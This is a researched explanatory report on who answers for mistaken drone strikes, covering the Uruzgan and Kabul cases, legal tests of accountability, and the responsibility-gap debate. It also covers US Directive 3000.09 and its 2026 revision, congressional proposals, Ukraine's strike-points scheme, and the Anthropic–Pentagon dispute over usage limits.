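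Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was harmless, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly. He credited the captain with patience but found that the captain lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The US Air Force (2010) pointed out that McHale's report described failures by both ground and air units.

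A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, but it is an administrative penalty and doesn't find anyone guilty of a crime.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard in Kabul. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. After it stopped near a building they linked to the Islamic State, they interpreted his errands as preparations for a bombing. The New York Times later found that the containers he loaded into the car probably held water.

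The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, and that the strike team had missed the child. He added that the child was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA warned of children at the site, but only when the missile was seconds from impact.

The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before it admitted the mistake. According to military documents that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit, analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes. In his investigation, Said blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted recommendations from two senior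 commanders, who had not proposed punishing anyone.

Critics say that military investigations too often treat civilian deaths as regrettable accidents and overlook misconduct or systemic failures. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports this criticism, citing two articles on the Kabul strike.

### What was wrong before autonomy?

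In both strikes, people who suspected an attack early on interpreted later evidence to fit that suspicion. Different teams held different pieces of the evidence, and a warning about children was either weakened before it reached the decision-maker or arrived too late. In Uruzgan, the office that should have tested the captain's conclusion barely took part. All of these problems can occur without an autonomous weapon.

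Better software might have fixed some of these problems. It could have shown the captain the screeners' own words, "two children", thirty seconds after they typed them. But it could also have used the report only to lower the convoy's threat score, say from 0.91 to 0.87, without showing the captain why the score had changed.

More automation would also change the investigation. McHale asked the pilot why he had added the word "possible" and got an answer. An investigator can't interview a recognition program. Unlike a pilot's memory, however, the program can be rerun with one input changed at a time, provided the brigade has kept the exact version and its inputs.

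### Five kinds of accountability

After a strike like the one on the crane lorry, lawyers and officers could apply several different tests.

| Kind of accountability | What someone must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | An act or omission broke the state's international obligations, and the state answers for whoever was behind it | The state owes reparation |
| Guilt for a war crime | A person committed or took part in a serious violation, with the required intent or knowledge | Prison |
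| Command responsibility | People under a superior's effective control committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |
| Military discipline | A service member disobeyed an order or fell short of a duty | Reprimand, loss of rank or dismissal |
| Manufacturer's liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Compensation |

State responsibility has the widest reach because nobody has to identify a guilty individual. Bo and colleagues explain that, under the general rules, a state can be responsible without fault or damage unless the specific rule it broke requires them. It can also be responsible for an omission, so a state that skipped a required legal review of the recognition software has broken its obligations even if investigators never work out why the software mislabelled the lorry.

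A mistaken strike isn't always a breach of the law of armed conflict. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland argues that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by a malfunction. A network makes it harder to determine whether a mistake was a breach, since the error might have come from poor training images, a false radio match or a careless analyst. The state is also responsible for a private developer's conduct only in certain cases, such as when the developer acts on its instructions or under its control. The right to bring a claim usually belongs to another state, so the driver's family would depend on its own government to pursue one.

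Criminal guilt depends much more on what a person was thinking. A commander who attacks a lorry knowing that it is civilian has committed a war crime, but one who honestly and reasonably believes that it is a launcher, as labelled, has not. The case is harder when a commander knows that the software often confuses crane lorries with launchers and attacks without checking further. Additional Protocol I covers attacks made "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary takes to include recklessness. The International Criminal Court's statute requires intent, and many scholars think that recklessness isn't enough. Ordinary carelessness doesn't meet either standard, and neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a war crime in itself.

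In a network, the person who takes a risk may not understand it. The developer may know the software's error rate with lorries, while the commander knows only the score on the screen. Prosecutors could accuse the developer of assisting a crime, but under the court's statute they would have to show that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The developer may also be one of several teams, and may have finished the work years before the war.

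Command responsibility does not solve these problems when everyone acted in good faith. The doctrine makes superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates, including crimes they should have known about. Some scholars argue that a commander would be negligent to ignore an available update that made a weapon more accurate. But if the software mislabelled the lorry and nobody acted in bad faith, there was no crime for the superior to prevent. Some writers compare an autonomous weapon to a subordinate, but that would require a machine that can form intent, and it conflicts with the 2019 guiding principles, which keep responsibility with humans.

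Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness. American military law defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. This standard is hard to apply to a network, where everyone may have followed their own procedure. The analyst may have left a plausible label unchanged, the targeting officer accepted the ranking, and the commander approved the top item in the time available. Automation bias may have kept them from noticing the risk. Armed forces also have a great deal of discretion in disciplining their own members, as the different outcomes in Uruzgan and Kabul suggest.

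Manufacturers have strong legal protection, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. After an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the government and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over combat.

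The idea of a defect also fits recognition software badly. If the contract requires 99 correct labels out of 100, the software may be working as specified when it gets the hundredth wrong.

### Why does autonomy make accountability harder?

Bo and colleagues, who include Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give four reasons. States disagree about what existing law requires of people who develop and use these weapons. Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder to separate an accident from a breach. Many people contribute, from programmers to commanders, so it is unclear who owed which duty. Finally, investigators may struggle to reconstruct what opaque software did, although digital logs could also help them. (Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute attributes the same list to Boulanin but gives the last item as the difficulty of foreseeing what a system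 will do, which the study discusses under unpredictability.)

Responsibility for the Uruzgan strike was hard to assign because many people contributed to it, even though no autonomous system was involved, and lawyers were arguing about recklessness long before armed drones existed. Unpredictable software is the newest of these obstacles to accountability, and it is the basis of the best-known philosophical objection to autonomous weapons.

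### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because nobody foresaw or controlled its behaviour. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He reasoned that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its own rules as it learns, its makers and operators can do neither, so it would be unjust to blame them, but the machine can't be blamed either.

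In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who would be responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people, and the more freely it chooses, the less responsible they are for its choices. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that soldiers can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

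The usual reply is that the commander is accountable for choosing to use the weapon. Carey argues in his Lieber Institute article that a commander who employs an autonomous system "is employing a weapon", and that both the commander and the state keep their legal obligations. If a weapon is too unpredictable to use lawfully, the commander can decide not to launch it, and is accountable for launching it anyway. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that an army could assign responsibility to the commander by rule, but thought this would be unfair if the weapon really made its own choices.

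For the drones now in use, the case for holding the commander responsible is stronger than Sparrow allowed. Matthias was worried about machines that keep learning during use, and Bo and colleagues report that some states have said they would never deploy such weapons. Testers can estimate the error rate of a recognition program that stays the same between updates. Suppose the program mistakes 1 in 100 civilian lorries for launchers, and drones acting on its labels will come across 500 of them over a summer. The commander can't foresee which lorries the drones will attack but can expect about five mistakes, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. That knowledge is enough to make the commander answerable for accepting the risk.

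It doesn't follow that the commander is guilty of killing each driver. The law has no good category for someone who knowingly accepts a small risk hundreds of times, especially if the drones also destroy real launchers that would have killed people. That leaves a gap between a serious harm and a modest fault, which a state can partly fill by paying compensation and explaining what happened.

Longo reports that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public explanation from the authorities, or nobody who had the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon eventually gave a public explanation but blamed no individual. At the Kandahar command post, the failure was one of prevention, because the person assigned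 to check lacked the experience to do it well.

### Can the wrong person take the blame?

People may also blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if designers and managers had more influence over the result. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation.

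The operator in the orchard strike is an obvious candidate because they marked the target and launched the drones, and their name is on the last human action in the log. But the label, the choice of weapon and the approval came from elsewhere, and after the jamming began the operator could neither see the target nor stop the attack. According to research cited by Longo, effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The operator lacked that power and knowledge for the last two kilometres.

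Uruzgan fits Elish's argument only in part. The investigators criticized the drone crew most harshly, and the crew were the most visible people in the transcripts. They couldn't control the staffing in Kandahar or their camera's narrow field of view, but it seems fair to hold them answerable for what they told the captain, which they did control. McChrystal's reprimands also went well up the chain of command, the opposite of what Elish's argument would lead us to expect.

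An army that took her warning too far could excuse operators who ignored clear evidence. Longo recommends that reviews distinguish between people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed about what the rule should be. The army should discipline a pilot who conceals a report of children, but give an overloaded analyst a smaller queue or more training.

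### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that don't depend on who fired the weapon. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own.

*Tracking* means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the relevant facts around it. The system includes people and procedures as well as machines. *Tracing* means that the outcome must lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and accepted that others could rightly hold them accountable for it.

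In the original orchard strike, the commander wanted to stop the launcher and spare the farmhouse. The system responded to both aims when the software recommended attack drones over howitzers and the targeting officer could overrule that recommendation. After the link failed, the lead drone responded only to the launcher's image. If an ambulance had approached, everyone at the command post would have had a reason to call off the attack, but nothing in the system could have acted on that reason.

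So the strike met the tracking condition until the jamming, but after that it failed the condition for any new fact about civilians. How much this matters depends on how likely such a fact was to arise. If no vehicle had used the road for a month, the failure would matter little.

A network can fail at tracking even when none of its parts are autonomous. In Uruzgan, the presence of two children was the kind of fact the captain had reason to consider, but people weakened the report before it reached him.

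Whether the outcome of the orchard strike can be traced to a person depends on which commander approved it. The commander who spent four minutes on the evidence may have known what the score was based on, and that the drone would finish the attack without a link. If so, the outcome traces to that commander. The commander who spent eight seconds may have known none of this. The developer understood the recognition software but had never heard of the farmhouse, and the analyst knew about the farmhouse but perhaps not about the terminal guidance. No single person understood the whole strike, though together they did, so on a strict reading the strike fails the tracing condition.

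Longo's version of the test is looser. An institution can pass it as well as a person, and either need only have been "in a position to understand" the system. The eight-second commander skipped a course that explained the scores, so he or she might pass. This version prevents officers from escaping responsibility by staying ignorant, but almost any headquarters with a training programme could pass it on paper.

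Both conditions concern moral responsibility more than legal guilt. A commander who understood a drone perfectly and used it to murder civilians would satisfy the tracing condition, and tracing the strike back to that commander would lead to a prosecution. The conditions are more useful before a strike, when an army can still train someone or change a display.

In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) doubts that meaningful human control is the right standard. Engineers and soldiers usually take "control" to mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has after launching an autonomous weapon. Verdiesen therefore prefers the term "human oversight", which also covers the institutions around the weapon. The disagreement is partly about words, since the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control don't require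 direct control either. But Verdiesen is right that an officer who hears "control" may expect to be able to abort the strike after launch.

### What should the record contain?

Investigators need good evidence about who knew what to apply any of these tests. McHale could compare the screeners' chat messages with the pilot's radio calls because the military had kept both. If it had kept only the radio calls, "possible children" would have looked like the screeners' own words.

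A useful record of the crane lorry strike would contain at least the following. The entries are invented.

| What to record | Example | What an investigator could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor disagreement | The scout's image suggests a launcher, but an acoustic sensor detects an ordinary lorry engine | Who saw the disagreement, and why didn't they take another picture? |
| Confidence | The score moved between 0.71 and 0.87 for a minute before approval | Did the commander see only the final figure? |
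| Timing | Approval came eight seconds after the target appeared on the commander's screen | Was there a military reason to hurry? |
| Software version and settings | The recognition model was four days old, with an alert threshold of 0.70 | Who tested the update, and who chose the threshold? |
| Human actions | The analyst opened the clip and left the label unchanged | Had the analyst checked the label, or only seen it? |
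| Original messages | A scout operator typed "maybe a crane" | Where did this warning go? |

Oktenli wants such a record to be impossible to alter. In practice, engineers can make changes easy to detect, for example by giving each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. Longo adds that records should capture people's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Otherwise, reviewers who know that the lorry was civilian will find it hard to judge how it looked before the strike.

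Britain has argued that the recording systems in autonomous weapons might improve accountability. That is plausible for a drone's movements, but a machine-learning program's log may record inputs and outputs without showing how the program got from one to the other. Outside investigators also depend on states to share their evidence, as Bo and colleagues note, so even a complete log doesn't help the driver's family if the state keeps it secret.

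Even a complete, public record would not settle who is responsible. In the invented example, the update made the error more likely, the analyst did not change the label, nobody acted on the warning about a crane, and the commander hurried, all of which contributed to the death. To decide who was at fault, an investigator also needs to know whose job it was to check the label, how much care that job required, and whether the person had the time and authority to do it. If the rules gave the job to nobody, the log will not show that anyone broke a duty, and the fault may lie with whoever wrote the rules. The record may also be based on false inputs.

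Longo suggests assigning these duties by role before anything goes wrong. Interface engineers would answer for how clearly the display shows uncertainty, operators for when they intervene, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. Each person's responsibility should match their actual power. An analyst with 20 seconds per target can't fairly be held responsible for investigating each one, so that responsibility moves up to whoever set the pace.

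Said's review of the Kabul strike shows why such duties matter. Once he found the child on the video, the remaining question was how carefully the strike team should have looked, which depends on the standard the military sets.

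## How do armed forces approve, organise and limit networked drones?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets much of the standard for American drones that steer themselves or choose their own targets. It assigns duties to the officials who approve a weapon, the engineers who test it and the commanders who use it. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite.

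### What does Directive 3000.09 cover?

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that apply non-lethal force. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed aircraft, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. It covers the attack drones in the orchard strike because they can finish an attack by themselves once the operator has marked the target. It probably doesn't cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact.

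Every weapon under the directive needs a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". This matters especially for swarms, because drones that each follow their rules correctly can still behave unexpectedly as a group.

Testing continues after the first version passes. Suppose the attack drones fly home when they lose contact, and engineers reprogram them to search for a new target instead. Searching would be a new operating state that needs its own tests, and the new way of entering that state might require another operational test of the whole system. The drones would also become autonomous weapons, which usually need approval from three senior officials.

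The directive sets no maximum error rate. Officials must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. According to the glossary, they don't have to eliminate the risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, because an attack drone that never attacks is useless. But the public can't tell whether "acceptable" means one mistaken attack in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

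### Two senior reviews

Three officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three review it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third reviewer | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
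| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the displays, training and procedures allow it too |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
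| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

"Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service can't skip the second review by calling the drones it flies in combat an experiment.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside the original approval. Retraining the recognition software on sharper pictures of launchers might require only new tests, but adding lorries to its target list should require both reviews again.

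### Who can skip the reviews?

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets. The directive also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that target only equipment, if they defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, or if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling its electronics, are exempt too.

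The original orchard strike is exempt because the commander chose the launcher. No exemption covers the standing order to attack any launcher for an hour, because the drones would choose the targets. The brigade couldn't switch to that order on its own authority. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. Unless the reviewers had already approved the drones for that use, three officials in Washington would have to sign off on changing one permission in the command software.

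The exemption for defending drones is the easiest to stretch. Unlike the exemption for crewed bases and vehicles, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. A planner could argue that an escort drone is defending the drones behind it when it finds and destroys an air-defence radar, even far inside enemy territory. An operator would need to be able to step in, but jamming could prevent this.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. A waiver doesn't remove the requirements for testing, legal review or human judgment. But the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require anyone to tell Congress about it.

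### What does the directive not require?

The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often describe it as if it did. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

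Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, but it is still cited as if it did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published after the June 2026 order, quotes an unnamed Defense Department official who cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may well describe what units do in most strikes, but a unit with the right approvals could stop keeping a human in the loop.

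The Pentagon doesn't have to publish its reviews either, so it is hard to know whether it has carried any out. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report quoted by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon.

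Ten years without a full review could mean that nobody proposed a weapon that needed one, or that offices kept finding that their weapons were exempt. The directive requires officials to record each exemption, so the Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the number of exemptions and reviews each year, without naming any weapons.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system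 after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortage is clearer, because the office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

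### What changed in 2026?

On 9 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a "wartime-speed" programme. The memoranda promised an "AI-first" force. In a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users want.

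President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it also rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

NSPM-11 calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum doesn't specify when correction must be possible. An engineer who fixes the recognition software the day after it wrongly identifies a crane lorry as a target has taken corrective action, but too late to protect the driver.

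CSIS notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, which is a good argument for reviewing the directive annually. But the rules could then change between the first and second reviews of a drone that takes three years to develop.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead American weapons to hit friendly troops or civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then withdraw access to their bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

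This worry is more specific than the usual one about machines making mistakes, and the example of the false radio signal shows it is plausible. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from a targeting recommendation, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had heard nothing.

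Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy, and that the drafters of the current directive had meant it to adapt to new technologies. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about the use of force.

In late July, Just Security treated the revision as still to come. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it. Until a new text is public, the 2023 directive is the latest version outsiders can assess, and they can only guess whether the new rules loosen or tighten human control.

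### What would Congress add?

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these rules into law through the annual defence bill for 2027, which it finished drafting on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but adds conditions.

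| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", without a definition | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force |
| Intervention | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off; the weapon must break off or seek input if it can't finish as intended | Supervision by operators, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control |
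| Records | Relevant staff can audit the technology and its data sources | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | Data collection after fielding, but no shared register | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The records and the repository would be the biggest gains. Records of the logic behind target selection would help an investigator learn why software labelled a crane lorry as a launcher. The repository would show which mistakes are common before one kills somebody, provided units report near misses honestly.

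The fail-safe for manual control needs clearer wording. Nobody can take manual control of a drone once jamming has cut its link, so a strict reading would rule out the terminal guidance that many drones now use. A looser reading would require only that the drone accept manual control while its link works, which would add little to current designs.

The committee also wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress accepted both proposals, the office would have to examine more weapons with far fewer people.

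Much of the text follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. NOTUS points out that the bill never explains what appropriate human judgment would look like. The commander who approves a strike after eight seconds could comply with both the bill and the directive.

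The committee's draft isn't law. The House writes its own version each year, and both chambers have to pass one agreed text, so negotiators could still change or drop the Senate's conditions. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still pressing Congress to include strong safeguards. The defence act for 2026 had already ordered the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

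### Who commands the drones?

The United States is also changing who builds and directs its drone forces. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for all unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own component to work with it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

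Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included permission for one in its draft of the defence bill. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

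The Senate's version would make the new Autonomous Warfare Command responsible for preparing forces, joint training and doctrine. It would employ its forces through other commands, so it would not necessarily approve strikes. A drone unit might get its aircraft and training from the new command but its targets from a regional commander. This arrangement could improve oversight if every unit learns the same procedures, but it could also make responsibility less clear, because the officer who approves a strike would depend on training and software settings that another command controls.

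The mission Vincent quotes is about building cheap, plentiful drones and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy spends more on defence than the drones cost. It does not mention human judgment. The directive's reviewers are outside the new command, so they could still refuse a weapon its commander wanted, unless the revised directive changes who reviews weapons.

Ukraine made a similar change earlier. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered a separate branch for drones in February 2024, and the Unmanned Systems Forces was formally established that June. Robert Brovdi, who had built one of the best-known drone units, took command a year later. The branch has its own regiments, but ordinary Ukrainian brigades have drone units too. In Andreasen's account of Delta, the commander responsible for the area approves the attack, so a pilot from one organisation can strike on the authority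 of another.

Legal advisers usually work with the commander, not with the drone crew. Additional Protocol I requires states to make them available to commanders at the appropriate level. In Uruzgan, an adviser was available to the command post, but nobody called. A lawyer at the brigade can ask about the farmhouse but may not know that somebody lowered the confidence threshold last week.

The software teams are even further from the brigade commander. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs Delta, a company supplies Maven, and the administrators of Russia's Glaz/Groza send out updates over Telegram. A brigade commander can order an analyst to look again, but can't order a contractor in another country to restore last month's model. Whoever manages the contract has to arrange that, and a target such as a mobile launcher will probably have moved by then.

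### What if a strike earns points?

Ukraine rewards its drone units for confirmed strikes. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units submit video, officials check it and award points, and the units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that the number of units taking part had grown from 95 to 400 in about two months. The government had doubled the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12, and using a drone to take a soldier prisoner earned 120 points.

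The scheme sends equipment to the units that use it well, and it lets the government change priorities across the front without issuing new orders. It also gives units a reason to film their strikes, which provides investigators with evidence they might otherwise lack. The reward for taking prisoners shows that points can encourage restraint.

The weakness of awarding points for strikes is that a crew normally earns nothing for deciding not to attack. Suppose a crew gets 50 points for destroying a launcher and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the object on its screen is one. If officials award points only for real launchers, attacking earns an average of 30 points (0.6 × 50), while holding fire earns none.

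If crews were fined 75 points for hitting the wrong object, the crew would break even, because 0.4 × 75 and 0.6 × 50 are both 30. If the army wanted crews to hold fire unless they were at least 90 percent sure, the fine would have to be 450 points, since 0.1 × 450 = 0.9 × 50. A fine nine times as large as the reward would give crews a strong reason to hide their mistakes.

Crews have other reasons to be careful, including the law, their own consciences and the cost of a wasted drone. There is no public evidence that the points have led a Ukrainian unit to attack civilians, but the points could still affect smaller choices, such as whether to finish off a damaged vehicle with a crew nearby or wait for a second picture.

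Russia pays individual soldiers for destroying enemy equipment. Its Ministry of Defence said in June 2023 that more than 10,000 soldiers had received these bonuses, which included 100,000 roubles for a tank. Cash for a soldier probably creates a stronger personal temptation than new equipment for a whole unit.

American officers do not collect points, but their commanders can create similar pressure by praising the number of targets struck. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. No public evidence shows that software chose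 the school or that a drone hit it. But a faster system would not have corrected the old label, and officers with more targets to approve have less time to notice such errors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

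The dispute was about a narrower kind of use than it might seem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites press reports that American forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. NOTUS adds that it reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily prevent such use if a person approved each target. The advocacy group argues that the spread of AI through military operations is now more urgent than autonomy. The orchard example illustrates this, because a strike based on the commander's eight-second decision would satisfy Anthropic's condition.

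There is a serious case for letting a supplier set such limits. The developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else and may know that it isn't reliable enough to choose targets. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit while governments disagree about whether the law requires control over each attack. The Pentagon can relax its own directive at any time, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. A company should also be free to turn down work on a weapon it doesn't want to help build.

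The case against letting suppliers limit military use is at least as serious. Voters can remove a government, Congress can question a defence secretary, and a court martial can try an officer, but none of them controls a company's terms of use. The supplier usually can't see classified operations, so it would have to guess whether its terms were being broken. A network that combines models from four suppliers might be subject to four sets of limits, and soldiers could discover one of them in the middle of an attack. When SpaceX blocked unauthorised Russian Starlink terminals, the decision suited Ukraine, but it also showed that one company can affect a war.

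Much of this disagreement disappears if the argument is about when the supplier has control. NSPM-11 forbids arrangements that would let a company block, disable or weaken an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is hard to fault, because a commander who has planned a mission around a program needs to know that it will still work during the mission.

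Limits that both sides agree on before the sale are different. If the Pentagon knows that a model will refuse to choose targets, and tests it in that form, the refusal is a limit of the product, like a drone's range. Officials who need something else can buy another model or build one. The "any lawful use" policy rules out such agreements. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. A supplier who fears losing all its government work has less reason to admit that its model isn't ready for a weapon.

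The Pentagon has a better claim than its suppliers to the final say over how its forces fight, but that doesn't entitle it to any particular company's product. A supplier's refusal to sell is no substitute for public rules, because a competitor may accept the terms the supplier rejected.

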